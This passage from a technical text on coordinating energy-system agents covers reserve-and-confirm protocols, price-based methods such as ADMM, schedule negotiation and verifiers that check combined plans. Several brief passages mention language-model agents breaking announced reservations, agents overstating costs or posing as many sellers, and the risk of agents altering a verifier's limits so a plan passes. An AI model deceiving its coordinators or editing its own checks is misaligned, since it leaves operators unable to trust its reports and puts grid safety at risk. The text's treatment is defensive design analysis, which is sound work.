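In a database, the coordinator can send all the confirmations at once, because a computer that has prepared a change can complete it later. An auction doesn't allow this delay, so the company should first confirm the decisions that free capacity, then those that use it. If the process stops halfway, the company will have spare capacity instead of a shortfall.

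If the maintenance agent doesn't answer by 10:10, the coordinator can't tell whether the agent has crashed, the network has lost its reply, or the agent has already booked the crew. A power company that cancels its plan still has to submit a bid by noon, unlike a bank, which can cancel a transfer and leave both accounts as they were.

It therefore needs a default, such as assuming that the unit will be out and selling 160 MW. If both units run, the company loses €4,000 in profit, or €50 on each of the other 80 MWh. If it sells 240 MW and one unit is out, it loses €16,000 compared with selling 160 MW. The cautious default is better whenever the chance of an outage is above 20%, which seems likely here because the agent had already found a crew.

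The coordinator can also stop responding. An agent that has agreed to the plan then doesn't know whether the others have received the order to go ahead, and in a database it may have to keep its records locked until the coordinator recovers. A repair crew won't wait indefinitely, so the reservations in the table expire at 11:30.

Expiry times can lead agents to commit to incompatible plans. Suppose the coordinator is late and sends both confirmations at 11:29. The bidding agent receives its copy at once and submits the order for 240 MW. The other copy takes two minutes to arrive, and by then the maintenance agent's reservation has expired and it has committed to the crew. The company will be 80 MW short. If the maintenance agent reports this straight away, the bidding agent can still reduce its order before noon. The steps in the table avoid the problem because the bidding agent submits nothing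 until the maintenance agent has acted. Reservations that last past noon would also help, but a crew that has to wait that long may take another job.

An agent's permission can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent negotiates for several days over server hardware. The company mistakenly authorises $20,000 instead of $10,000 and later corrects the limit, but the agent checked it only at the start and closes a deal above $10,000. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agents on both sides restate the terms before committing, and that the people responsible then have some time to cancel. For a day-ahead bid, that time has to end before noon.

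Language-model agents often break promises they have announced, so a chat message is an unreliable way to make a reservation. Ordinary software should record each reservation and block any conflicting booking.

### Finding a plan through prices

Reserve and confirm can test a plan, but somebody has to propose one. *Dual decomposition* finds one through repeated price offers, like those described earlier for the fifty batteries. Suppose several agents have to supply D megawatts at the lowest total cost. The coordinator announces a price, λ, and each agent i chooses the output xᵢ that gives it the highest profit:

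maximise λxᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ(xᵢ) is the agent's cost of producing xᵢ. The coordinator adds up the answers and changes the price:

new λ = old λ + α × (D − total output)

The number α sets how strongly the price reacts to a shortage. Suppose D is 130 MW for one hour. Unit A's next megawatt-hour costs 40 + 0.2*a* euros when it produces *a* megawatts, and unit B's costs 50 + 0.2*b* euros when it produces *b* megawatts. Each unit increases its output until the next megawatt-hour would cost more than the price. The table starts at a price of €50 and uses an α of 0.05.

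| Round | Price per MWh | A | B | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50 | 50 MW | 0 MW | 80 MW |
| 2 | €54 | 70 MW | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| 3 | €56 | 80 MW | 30 MW | 20 MW |
| 4 | €57 | 85 MW | 35 MW | 10 MW |

The shortage halves each round, and the coordinator stops when the shortage is small enough to ignore. The price approaches €58, where A produces 90 MW and B produces 40 MW. Neither unit has to disclose its costs, as with the price for the shared line in the previous section. But if α is 0.2, the price alternates forever between €50, where production is 80 MW too low, and €66, where it is 80 MW too high.

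Prices alone can also fail when the cost per MWh is constant. Suppose both units can produce anything from 0 to 100 MW at €50 per MWh. Just below €50 they produce nothing, and just above it they produce 200 MW together. At exactly €50 they earn the same at any output, so they have no reason to produce a total of 130 MW.

The method that Doh Dinga and colleagues use, the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), solves this with its penalty on large changes between rounds. A generator chooses its output as follows:

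maximise λxᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ) − (ρ/2) × (xᵢ − (previous xᵢ − I))²

As before, I is the surplus per participant, and the price falls by ρ × I after each round. The target in the inner brackets is the agent's previous output minus its share of the surplus. If the two units start at zero and 130 MW is missing, I is −65 and each gets a target of 65 MW. At a price of €50, both choose exactly 65 MW, so the penalty is zero and doesn't affect what they earn.

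The coordinator stops when its measures of the remaining imbalance and of the change in the agents' decisions since the last round are both small. If the first measure is more than ten times the second, the coordinator doubles ρ, and if the second is more than ten times the first, it halves ρ. In the researchers' simulations, reaching the stopping point took about 1,000 rounds on average, whether there were 30 agents or several hundred. The coordinator waits for all the agents in every round, so the slowest agent determines how long the round takes, and an agent that never responds stops the process.

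### Replacing a silent agent with a forecast

The master's thesis *Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems with Communication Delays and Failures* (Talukder, 2025) simulates 25 electrically heated homes in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, during a winter week. The homes use ADMM to shift their heating away from busy hours. When a home stops responding, the coordinator replaces its replies with a forecast based on its past consumption, the weather and the time, so that coordination can continue.

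This worked well with up to about 10% of the homes silent, only two or three of the 25. Beyond that, peak demand and costs rose steadily as the share of silent homes increased to 30%, the highest tested. The forecasts predict a home's usual consumption, not how it would have responded to the price, so the remaining homes have to do all the shifting.

The simulated coordinator started with information about which homes had failed. Talukder suggests that a real coordinator could set a time limit for replies, or have each home regularly send a short "heartbeat" message to show it is still connected. The coordinator should allow a few missed heartbeats so that it doesn't treat network delays as failures.

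Forecasts work well for households because their habits are fairly regular and each household is a small part of the total. They are much less useful for predicting what the company's maintenance agent will do. If a forecast shows that a gas unit is 90% likely to run, the bidding agent still can't determine whether the crew is coming tomorrow.

### Two units that no price can coordinate

Real gas units usually can't produce any amount of power between zero and their maximum. Suppose two units can each be off or produce between 60 and 100 MW. Fuel costs €50 per MWh, starting a unit costs €1,000, and customers need 130 MW for one hour. Running both units at 65 MW each would cost €8,500.

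No price leads to this plan if each owner maximizes its own profit. Above €50, every additional megawatt-hour is profitable, so any unit that runs will run at 100 MW. At that output it earns 100 × (price − €50), which covers the €1,000 start-up cost only if the price is at least €60.

| Price per MWh | Each owner's best choice | Total supply |
|---|---|---|
| Below €60 | Off | 0 MW |
| Exactly €60 | Off or 100 MW, with no profit either way | 0, 100 or 200 MW |
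| Above €60 | 100 MW | 200 MW |

At 65 MW each, the owners would need about €65.40 per MWh to break even. But at that price each could make about €540 by running at 100 MW instead.

ADMM doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose both units are off at first, the price is €50 and ρ is 0.1. The penalty for staying off is too small to justify a €1,000 start, so the price rises to €56.50 and then to €63, at which point both units start and run at 100 MW. The surplus pushes the price down until both switch off again, and the cycle repeats without the units ever producing 130 MW in total. If ρ is 1, both units settle on 65 MW in the first round, but the price is still €50, so each owner loses the €1,000 it spent on starting. The penalty exists only in the calculation, so an owner free to ignore it would leave its unit off.

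Doh Dinga and colleagues saw similar cycles in larger simulations. After they added a single either-or rule, that storage can't charge and discharge at the same time, the price method reached a solution within 48 hours in only about 27% of runs. More computing power hardly helped, raising the share from 23% on a 16-core machine to 30% on one with 128 cores.

The coordinator therefore needs a *repair step* that first decides which units are on. Of the four possible combinations, only the one with both units on can supply 130 MW. The coordinator then divides the output, for example into 65 MW each. It has to instruct the owners to produce these amounts, since at any price above €50 both would prefer to produce 100 MW. If it pays them €50 per MWh, it also has to pay each owner €1,000 for starting, much like the make-whole payments in central commitment.

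It should also compare this plan with buying some of the power elsewhere. Running one unit at 100 MW costs €6,000, so buying the other 30 MW saves money if the price is below about €83 per MWh. Fifty units have more than a thousand trillion on-off combinations for a single hour, so the software has to rule out most of them without testing each one.

The repair restores some of the central control that prices were meant to replace. The coordinator has to know each unit's start-up cost and minimum output, and the owners have to follow its instructions.

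### Negotiating over whole schedules

Agents can also exchange complete schedules and keep revising them. Schrage, Radler and Nieße (2025) simulated this in *Coordination of Electrical and Heating Resources by Self-Interested Agents* with groups of 25 agents, each responsible for a small piece of equipment such as a solar panel, a heat pump or a battery. Each group had an electricity target and a heat target for every quarter-hour of a day. The agents kept their equipment's technical details and operating costs private.

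No coordinator runs the exchange. An agent checks its mailbox at regular intervals, and each new message starts three steps:

1. *Perceive*: the agent reads the sender's latest schedule and what the sender knows about everyone else's.
2. *Decide*: it works out how far the group is from its targets and looks for a better schedule of its own.
3. *Act*: if the new schedule brings the group closer to its targets, the agent adopts it and sends it to all the others.

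When no agent can find an improvement, the messages stop and the negotiation is over. In choosing a schedule, an agent also considers its own finances:

score = income from power and heat − fuel cost − penalty for the group's missed targets

Each version ran 50 times. In the first, which had gas-fired plants and no storage, the group met just under 70% of its targets. The plants produce heat and electricity in a fixed ratio, so they couldn't meet a high demand for heat without making too much electricity. Adding storage brought most runs close to the best possible result, with only two below 95%. A system of heat pumps, wind, solar and larger storage reached about 99%. The low result without storage was therefore due more to the equipment than to the protocol.

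The agents were only partly self-interested, because penalties large enough to produce these results outweighed their profits and made them act much like a team. When the researchers gave more weight to profits and let the agents consider selling on the market, the gas-fired plants held back power when prices were high and the group did worse. The method was much faster than an earlier distributed one, which took over 30 minutes, but slower than central methods, which take well under a minute. The researchers say that a journal rejected the paper and that they posted it after minor revisions.

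This kind of negotiation can stop too early. Suppose unit A from the 130 MW example runs at 100 MW and unit B is off, so 30 MW is missing. If B starts at its minimum of 60 MW, the group has 30 MW too much, which is no closer to the target. If A reduces its output, the shortage grows. Neither can improve the plan alone, although A at 70 MW and B at 60 MW would meet the target exactly. To find that plan, the agents must be able to propose joint changes, such as B offering to start at 60 MW if A goes down to 70 MW.

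In *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing*, Vassiliades (2026) proposes that agents state the chance of success for each action they offer and that a central clearinghouse select a first choice and a backup. Suppose a grid operator needs a small cut in demand, and failing to get it would cost €10,000. A building offers the cut for €500 with a 90% chance of success, and a battery offers it for €900 with a 99% chance. Including the cost of failures, the building costs €1,500 on average and the battery €1,000. Using the building first and the battery only if the building fails costs about €600 on average. This assumes that the battery charges nothing for waiting, that the two failures are unrelated and that the operator notices the first one in time. The clearinghouse would also compare each agent's stated chances with its results, so that it can discount the offers of overconfident agents.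 The paper reports no experiments.

### Why not let one program decide everything?

A single optimiser that knew every unit's costs and limits could avoid most of these difficulties. Doh Dinga and colleagues measured what the alternatives cost, using a model of Germany's electricity, heat, hydrogen and transport systems. They compared three methods:

- In *co-optimisation*, one program knows everything and schedules all the equipment.
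- In *price response*, the agents use the ADMM method described above.
- In a *market auction*, the agents forecast prices, submit bids and accept the result, with no further rounds.

The smallest test covered one day and 30 agents.

| Method | Operating cost | Compared with co-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optimisation | €314.2 million | – |
| Price response | €314.3 million | less than 0.1% higher |
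| Market auction | €344.8 million | 9.7% higher |

In the auction, battery owners expected the lowest prices later in the day and put off charging. The batteries therefore could not help meet an early-morning peak, and an expensive oil-fired plant had to run, which raised the price to about €210 per MWh.

Across 44 tests of different sizes, price response always stayed within 0.1% of the optimum, so spreading the calculation over many agents added almost no cost by itself. The auction's extra cost ranged from about 4% to 17%. It fell when there were more agents, when they could submit more detailed bids and when they planned further ahead. In the worst case, planning a week ahead instead of a day cut it from 17% to 9.7%. The extra cost came from agents bidding on limited forecasts with a program the researchers call a proof of concept, so better bidding might reduce it further.

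The model also left out network limits and limits on how fast generators can change their output. The researchers expect the auction to do even worse under network limits.

Scale is a weaker argument against a central optimiser than it may seem, because central co-optimisation solved every test, with up to about 350 agents and with the either-or rule for storage. It was the fastest of the three methods on small problems, but its computing time rose much faster than that of the others as the number of agents grew, and it needed more memory. The auction completed the whole set of tests about 30% faster on a 16-core machine and up to 70% faster on a 128-core one.

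Privacy and ownership are stronger objections. Van der Veen, Vos and van der Laan describe a prototype for Groningen Sea Ports, an industrial area in the Netherlands, in *Case-Based Insights into Local Multi-Commodity Energy System Integration*. They ruled out direct central control because each company has its own operating systems and needs to control its equipment for business and safety reasons. The companies are also competitors, but are used to trading energy with one another. Their agents therefore shared only bids, which state a quantity and a price, on local markets for electricity, heat and hydrogen.

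The trial simulated the industrial area over seven days with different weather, using computer models of 40 installations expected by 2030 and nine pieces of physical equipment in two laboratories. The agents matched about 30% of the traded energy locally, or 2 to 3 GWh a day. To find out how much local trade was possible, the researchers had set a high fee for trading outside the area, which they don't expect in reality.

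A later check showed that the trades would have loaded one part of the grid to 110% of its capacity. The local market had no limit for that part, so the agents had no reason to avoid overloading it. A central optimiser without the same limit could have caused the same overload, and the researchers conclude that the design has to include every physical limit that trading could break.

A central optimiser is also a *single point of failure*. If it stops, nobody gets a schedule, and if its data are wrong, everyone's schedule is affected. Price response and auctions share this weakness to some extent, because both need a coordinator. Agents that decide in a fixed order or negotiate over schedules don't need one.

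A central program is the obvious choice for the company with two gas units, because the company owns all the equipment, has all the data and could compare every combination in a moment. The case for separate agents becomes strong when the equipment has several owners who won't hand over control of it.

### Who can enforce the protocol?

Reid and colleagues divide systems of AI agents into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations govern their own agents but accept common rules. In *open environments*, no authority covers all the agents. The tiers apply to the protocols in this section roughly as follows.

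| Protocol | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Works by instruction | Works if the rules set deadlines | Depends on goodwill |
| Reserve and confirm | Works if software blocks conflicting bookings | Works if breaking a reservation is costly | Possible for small deals with money held in advance |
| Price iteration | Works, with a repair step for on-off units | Works if the final answers are binding | Unreliable, since agents can lie or leave |
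| Schedule negotiation | Works if the agents' goals fit together | Works with enforceable penalties | Unreliable for the same reason |
| Central optimiser | Works | Works only if the owners give it the power | Not possible |

A company can leave the first tier without noticing, for example when its maintenance agent books a repair crew and the contractor's own AI agent answers. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't govern and can't force to use its forms or keep a reservation.

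Most electricity markets belong in the second tier. The market's rules can require standard forms, make promises binding and record how each agent has behaved, but they don't make agents honest. In the first price example, suppose A overstates its cost by €4 per megawatt-hour. The price settles at €60 instead of €58, and A produces 80 MW instead of 90. A's profit rises from €810 to €960, while the buyers pay €260 more. The plan is still feasible, so a check of the physical limits wouldn't catch the lie.

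In an open environment, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile and limiting how much depends on it. They warn that one agent can pretend to be many. In an energy system, such an agent could offer the output of a hundred batteries that don't exist. A company could buy no more than 1 MW from any unknown seller, pay only after a meter has recorded the delivery, and keep enough reserve to cover a failed delivery. It would also have to limit its total purchases from unknown sellers, since a hundred of them might be the same agent.

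## Checking the combined plan before and during operation

A plan that all the agents have agreed on can still be impossible. In the Groningen trial, the companies' agents followed their protocol, but their trades would have loaded one part of the grid to 110% of its capacity. A *verifier* is a program, separate from the agents, that tests a plan against stated limits before anyone carries it out. It has to test the combined plan as well as each agent's part, because checking the parts separately can't reveal whether their total exceeds a shared limit.

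Long-term plans need the same kind of check. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents design regional power systems in simulation. One program found the cheapest way to build and run each design over a year, and another checked the voltage and current on typical local lines. Across 96 searches, the agents proposed 36 times a design that was cheaper than one already accepted but failed the local check. One of these, for Texas in 2035, left out a line upgrade, which would have saved 0.220% of the annual cost but caused three hours of low voltage.

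### What a system operator checks

Electricity divides among all the connected lines according to their electrical properties, regardless of the route in a contract, so the operator has to calculate where it will go. A *power-flow calculation* starts from what each unit produces and each place uses, and finds the voltages and line flows at which the power flowing into every point equals the power flowing out. The operator then compares the results with the limits of the equipment.

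The plan also has to work if any single element fails, such as a line or a generating unit. The city in the maintenance example uses 900 MW and has a 400 MW plant and two identical 500 MW lines. Suppose imports are cheap, so the plant sells only 300 MW and each line carries 300 MW. Supply matches demand, and both lines are well below their limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 600 MW, which is 100 MW over its limit. The operator therefore needs the plant to produce another 100 MW before any failure, even though neither the plant's owner nor the importers have made a mistake.

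In the *N−1 test*, software removes one element from a model of the grid, repeats the power-flow calculation, puts the element back and moves on to the next. A grid with 1,000 elements needs 96,000 calculations to cover a day in quarter-hour steps. Testing the simultaneous loss of every possible pair of elements would take about 500 times as many.

Network operators have long made these checks. NERC's *Standard TOP-002-2* (2006), a North American reliability standard since replaced by newer versions, required them to study conditions for the current day and the next, and to plan for the loss of any single component. It also required neighbouring operators to use identical limits for shared equipment. If one operator rated a shared line at 500 MW and the other at 450 MW, the first could approve a flow of 480 MW that the second considered unsafe.

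A language model is a poor substitute for a power-flow calculation. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to work out the flows on a standard 118-node network in 40 randomly varied cases. Without a solver, its line flows were wrong by about 99 MW on average, and the power entering and leaving a typical node differed by 83 MW. When the model could call an ordinary power-flow program and report the results, the average flow error fell to 0.0025 MW.

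### Checking capacity after the market closes

A market can balance on paper without enough power stations to supply the electricity, as happened in California in 2020. The state's grid operator, CAISO, therefore runs a second calculation, *residual unit commitment*, after the day-ahead auction. *Section 31 Day Ahead Market* (2026), part of CAISO's tariff in force since 1 May 2026, describes how it works. The software compares CAISO's demand forecast with the supply accepted in the auction, excluding virtual supply. If there is too little supply, it reserves more capacity, and if there is too much, it arranges for some units to be able to reduce their output. It chooses this capacity location by location so that using it wouldn't overload the lines.

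In the small California example, the auction balanced at 1,050 MW, of which 50 MW was virtual. The check counts only the 1,000 MW from real plants and compares it with the 1,100 MW needed for expected local use (950 MW) and exports (150 MW). This reveals the 100 MW shortfall a day ahead. No plant is left to supply it, but the operator has hours to look for imports or cut exports.

The operator's staff can adjust the forecast for things the bids don't show, such as a fire threatening a line or an outage that leaves less supply than owners offered. They have to record the reason, the hour and the size of each change. The operator can also correct for wind and solar bids that exceed the output it expects. If a wind farm has sold 100 MW but the operator expects it to produce only 60 MW, the operator can add the other 40 MW to the demand it plans for.

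The check still depends on what owners report. If the company with two gas units has sold 240 MW but hasn't reported that one unit is out, all 240 MW may count as real supply.

### A household with a 12 kW limit

In *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for a much smaller system, a simulated home in Japan. One language-model agent receives the household's request and passes parts of it to specialist agents for the washing machine, the dishwasher, the electric car and the heat pump. The first three each choose a starting time, and the heat-pump agent chooses a power level for every quarter-hour of the day. The home may draw no more than 12 kW in total, and the indoor temperature must stay between 22°C and 24°C from 9 am to 6 pm.

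By the study's formula, if it is 24°C inside and 32°C outside, the heat pump needs about 4.2 kW to stop the house from getting warmer. The car charges at 7.4 kW, which leaves 4.6 kW under the home's 12 kW limit, so the heat pump can run at the same time. If the dishwasher also starts, it uses 1.8 kW and leaves only 2.8 kW for the heat pump. The home then breaks either its power limit or its temperature limit, even though the car, heat pump and dishwasher are each within their own limits.

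The verifier, which the researchers call a *critic*, contains no language model. It tests each complete plan in several steps:

1. It checks that the plan has the right format and that each appliance can finish its cycle in the time allowed.
2. It works out from the starting times when each appliance will be on, instead of trusting the model's own list.
3. It calculates the indoor temperature for each quarter-hour from the one before.
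4. It adds up the power and compares the total with 12 kW.
5. If the plan passes, it runs all the checks again on exactly the same plan before releasing it.

If a plan fails, the critic returns feedback and the language model can revise the plan a limited number of times. The critic is *fail-closed*, meaning it rejects anything it can't confirm, including a missing or unreadable plan.

The researchers tested six versions of the Qwen 3.5 model, from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They later changed the feedback and reran the whole-home test with the two largest.

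| Task | Feedback after a failed check | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One appliance | Up to four checks in all | 45 of 54 (83.3%) |
| Heat pump alone, where a solution existed | Up to four checks in all | 0 of 108 |
| Whole home, first test | First violation only; up to four checks | 0 of 54 |
| Whole home, later test | Whole schedule; up to six checks | 6 of 6 |

The heat pump was hard to schedule because each setting changes the starting temperature for the next quarter-hour. Fixing the first violation often isn't enough, since the new setting can cause another one later. In the later test, the critic did part of the planning itself by supplying all 40 heat-pump settings from 8 am to 5:45 pm. It also named the conflicting appliances and asked for a complete new plan.

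The six successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Each model produced the same plan in all three runs, so there were only two different plans, both for the same home and day. The models also had more attempts and more time than in the first test, so it's hard to tell how much the fuller feedback helped. Although the system has separate specialists, the whole-home test passed all the decisions through a single interface. The test shows that a model can struggle to satisfy several limits at once, but it doesn't compare separate agents with a single one.

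A plan that passes the critic's checks can still be wasteful. An ordinary optimiser found a plan costing 1,343 yen, while the larger model's plan cost 18.56% more and the smaller one's 87.77% more. The abstract describes both as "slightly above" the optimum, which is hardly true of the second. The smaller model's heat pump used more than twice as much electricity as the optimiser's, but the critic did not flag this because it checks limits, not cost. The optimiser took about a twentieth of a second, compared with 34 and 85 seconds for the two models. Zhao and colleagues see the language model's role as understanding the household's request, and suggest that a future version could call the optimiser as a tool. That seems better, as long as the critic still checks the result.

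### Checking what agents tell each other

A critic that tests only the final plan relies on the agents' forecasts and measurements being correct. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) also checks the messages between agents. In its simulated rural grid, three agents run in sequence every 15 minutes. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates the voltage across the grid, and the third, a very small language model, decides how much to charge the batteries and how far to cut back wind and solar power.

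Physics links these messages to each other and to the meters. Suppose the forecaster reports that customers are using 8 MW and local wind farms are producing 3 MW. If both figures are right, about 5 MW, plus a little for losses, must be arriving from the main grid. If the meter at the substation shows 2 MW, at least one of the figures is wrong. GridAnchor calculates many such differences between expected and metered values, and a trained model uses them to score how suspicious each claim is.

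To control false alarms, it compares the score with those of correct claims from earlier days:

p = (1 + number of correct claims at least as suspicious) / (1 + number of correct claims)

If 9 out of 999 correct claims scored at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 1%. Raising an alarm whenever p is 5% or less would wrongly flag about 5% of correct claims. The three agents make about 300 claims per step, so this would cause about 15 false alarms per step. GridAnchor therefore uses a stricter rule when it tests many claims together. For it to flag only one of 300 claims, that claim's p must be below about 1 in 3,000.

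When GridAnchor flags a claim, it first tries to correct the information. It replaces a suspicious forecast with the last accepted value, reruns the voltage estimate and gets a new decision from the third agent. If that decision still looks wrong, an optimiser makes the smallest change that keeps the voltage within its limits, with a safety margin.

The researchers inserted errors on 16 simulated days. The table compares GridAnchor with the unprotected agents, a filter that adjusts every decision without first checking for errors, and a simpler detector that compares claims with a full power-flow simulation. "Out of range" is the share of all voltage values, across locations and time steps, that were outside the limits.

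| Protection | Voltage out of range | Renewable energy cut back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh |
| Filter on every decision | 0% | 50.0 MWh |
| Simulation-based detector, with GridAnchor's corrections | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 32.7 MWh |

The filter kept the grid just as safe but wasted about 50% more renewable energy. Finding the errors first avoids most of that waste, but it doesn't seem to require GridAnchor's complicated detector. The simpler detector did almost as well, and 16 days were too few to show a significant difference. On a detection score where 1 is perfect, GridAnchor reached 0.846 and the best of six simpler methods reached 0.837. Another method compared the first two agents' messages with those of several independently trained models, and the third agent's message with repeated answers from the same model. It reached 0.874 when given a threshold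 for how large an error had to be to matter.

Only 3 of the 257 errors inserted early in the chain, into the forecasts and voltage estimates, led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions began with the agent that made the final decision. In the worst case, a mistake in the units or scale of that agent's message raised the voltage at seven points on the grid above the 5% limit, to as much as 6.7% above normal. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage in that step was 4.3% above normal. A company that can afford only one check should probably put it on the final action.

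GridAnchor mostly missed old messages that were internally consistent, such as a forecast repeated from an hour or a day earlier, with a detection score of only 0.224. This gap is serious because stale figures have caused trouble on real grids. Pelican Point's wrong figure of 220 MW would probably also have passed such a check, since an idle turbine does not show up in the grid's measurements. Agents would therefore still need time stamps.

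The false-alarm control also worked less well in steps that contained a false claim. With a nominal rate of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate was 5.07% in steps without inserted errors, but it rose to almost 17% for correct claims around a false one. This happened because a wrong figure makes the figures linked to it look wrong too. An operator could therefore rely on an alarm more to detect an error than to identify which figure was wrong. All these results come from simulated grids and artificial errors, and larger language models may make different mistakes.

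### Trying a plan on a copy of the grid

A verifier can also test agents' plans on a simulated copy of the grid. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repair a grid with problems such as overloaded lines or customers cut off by a fault. One agent describes the grid, and a second plans a repair, which can involve operating switches, adding batteries or reducing demand. A third carries out the plan in the simulated copy, called a *sandbox*, which has no connection to the real equipment. A fourth checks whether the plan solved the problems without creating new ones. If the plan made no improvement, the system restores the copy to its earlier state, which is called *rollback*, and the planner tries again.

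The system evaluates the whole plan, so a repair can include steps that would fail on their own. A planner like this could propose the joint change that neither unit in the 130 MW negotiation example could make alone.

On test networks with up to 69 nodes, four of the six language models solved every case. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63% and 44%. The study didn't compare the repairs with those of a conventional optimiser, so it doesn't show how much more they cost than necessary. Some repairs would also take far longer in reality. The planner could add a battery in one step in the sandbox, while a network company would need months to install one.

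Rojas and colleagues had less success with a similar loop of diagnosis, action and checking. Their agent, built on the older GPT-4o, fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty grids. It repaired 61.5% of the cases on a 14-node network but only 23.1% on a 57-node network, where it often ran out of attempts. The two studies used different faults and allowed different repairs, so their success rates aren't comparable. Both, however, used a separate power-flow calculation, rather than the agent's own claim, to determine whether a repair had worked.

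Rollback is easy only in a simulation. A company can restore a file in a moment, but it can't take back an accepted bid or quickly reassemble a dismantled turbine. Companies therefore have to test the combined plan in a sandbox before they commit to it.

### Would self-interested agents produce a feasible plan?

The checks so far test a particular plan. A company or regulator designing the rules might also want to know in advance whether agents following their own interests will produce feasible plans. *Rational verification* is a way to check this. Conventional *model checking* tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system, but rational verification considers only the runs that could occur if the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

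For the company with two gas units, the property might be

G (power sold ≤ power available)

where G means "at every moment". Conventional model checking finds that the property can fail, because the agents can service a unit and still sell 240 MW. Whether it fails in equilibrium depends on how the company scores them. If we leave out strategies that involve random choices, the results are:

| How the company scores its agents | Equilibrium plans | Feasible? |
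|---|---|---|
| Both on the company's profit | Service the unit and sell 160 MW; or postpone and sell 240 MW | Yes, both |
| Separately, on maintenance costs and revenue | Service the unit and sell 240 MW | No |

Using the method, the company would correctly reject the second scoring system before losing any money. But it would accept the first, under which it can still lose €9,800 if the two agents follow different good plans. The method misses this loss because it assumes an equilibrium, in which the agents' choices fit together. Language-model agents may also behave unlike any equilibrium. In the shared-reserve experiment, they emptied a reserve that patient, selfish households would have preserved.

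*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a program that takes a model of the system, each agent's goal and a property, and checks whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. EVE can also construct the agents' strategies. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that can make binding agreements, by checking whether any group could gain by changing its strategies together. This would suit a case where the owners of several power stations might profit by scheduling their outages in the same week.

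The main obstacle is the size of the model, which has to list what happens for every combination of actions. If ten companies can each choose among 20 bids, there are about ten trillion combinations for every state of the market. Continuous quantities such as megawatts also have to be rounded to a limited number of steps. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, explain that with the usual logic for describing goals, the main verification problems are "2EXPTIME-complete". In the worst case, the computing time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. This equals 256 for n = 3, about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10 billion billion for n = 6.

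The same researchers show that the task is much easier when goals and properties take a restricted form, which still covers many rules about how a system should respond to events. Some versions then need only polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) extends the analysis to other goals, including those in "energy games", where a player must keep a store from falling below zero. These games are abstract, although the rule resembles a battery's. For now, rational verification looks most useful for testing a scoring system or a market rule on a small model, and it can't replace the power-flow check on tomorrow's schedule.

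### What a verifier cannot detect

A verifier can only test the limits that its designers include. Zhao and colleagues' critic doesn't check battery charge or how often a heat pump can safely switch on and off, so it would approve a plan that violated either limit. The agents must not be able to change the verifier's limits to make a plan pass.

The data can be wrong even when the limits are right. If the verifier and the bidding agent read the same outdated outage list, they will make the same mistake, so the verifier should get its data from a separate source where it can, such as a meter on the unit.

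Forecasts are especially hard to verify because nobody can measure tomorrow's wind. Rojas and colleagues had language models forecast a wind turbine's output, and their software could check little more than whether each answer had the right number of values and stayed between 0 and 1,500 kW. The false forecasts of 0 MW that reached AEMO in August 2025 would have passed this kind of range check. Comparing them with each farm's current output would have revealed the error, since the farms were still producing.

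A plan that only just passes also leaves no room for error. Suppose the household's plan runs the heat pump at 4.2 kW to hold the temperature at exactly 24°C. If the heat pump cools 10% less than assumed in the formula, the temperature rises to about 24.1°C in the first quarter-hour and the plan fails. Zhao and colleagues found that some approved plans became infeasible when the heat pump's effect changed by this much or the starting temperature changed by 2°C. A verifier can require a margin, but as with the shared line, a larger margin wastes more capacity.

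### After approval

A plan can also become infeasible after it has passed its check. Suppose that at noon on Monday the company sells 160 MW for a later hour, based on 100 MW from one gas unit and 60 MW of wind. At 3 pm, the wind forecast for that hour drops to 20 MW. The company can no longer undo the sale by rejecting the plan, but a new check shows that it is 40 MWh short. If it can buy this energy in the intraday market at €100 per MWh, it pays €4,000, compared with €12,000 if it discovers the shortfall only after delivery and the imbalance price is €300 per MWh.

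The verifier should therefore repeat its check whenever an important input changes, and also at regular intervals in case nobody reports a change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a version for real homes should reject outdated forecasts and withdraw its approval when measurements no longer match the plan. Approvals could also expire after a set time, as reservations do in a reserve-and-confirm protocol.

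Withdrawing approval from a plan is safe only if another plan can replace it. If a verifier rejects the company's bid at 11:58, submitting nothing leaves 160 MW of working capacity unsold. The company needs a cautious bid that has already passed the check, and enough time to submit it. Reusing yesterday's bid could be worse than submitting nothing, because both gas units may have been running yesterday.

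Bahi and Masrur's tests show that a poor fallback can make a system cut back far more renewable energy than necessary. In one version, they replaced every suspicious forecast and voltage estimate with the last accepted value. The old voltages were often so far from the current ones that the system needed a safety margin almost five times as large. On the days used for this test, it cut back 1,434 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 158 MWh for a controller that knew the true state of the grid. Bahi and Masrur then kept the last accepted values for forecasts only and used the verifier's corrected estimates for voltages.

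Fallbacks also have to be feasible together. If the fifty batteries on one feeder lose contact with their coordinator and all start charging at full power, they overload the feeder. The limit of 1.2 MW per battery would also work as a fallback, because each battery can follow it without receiving any messages.
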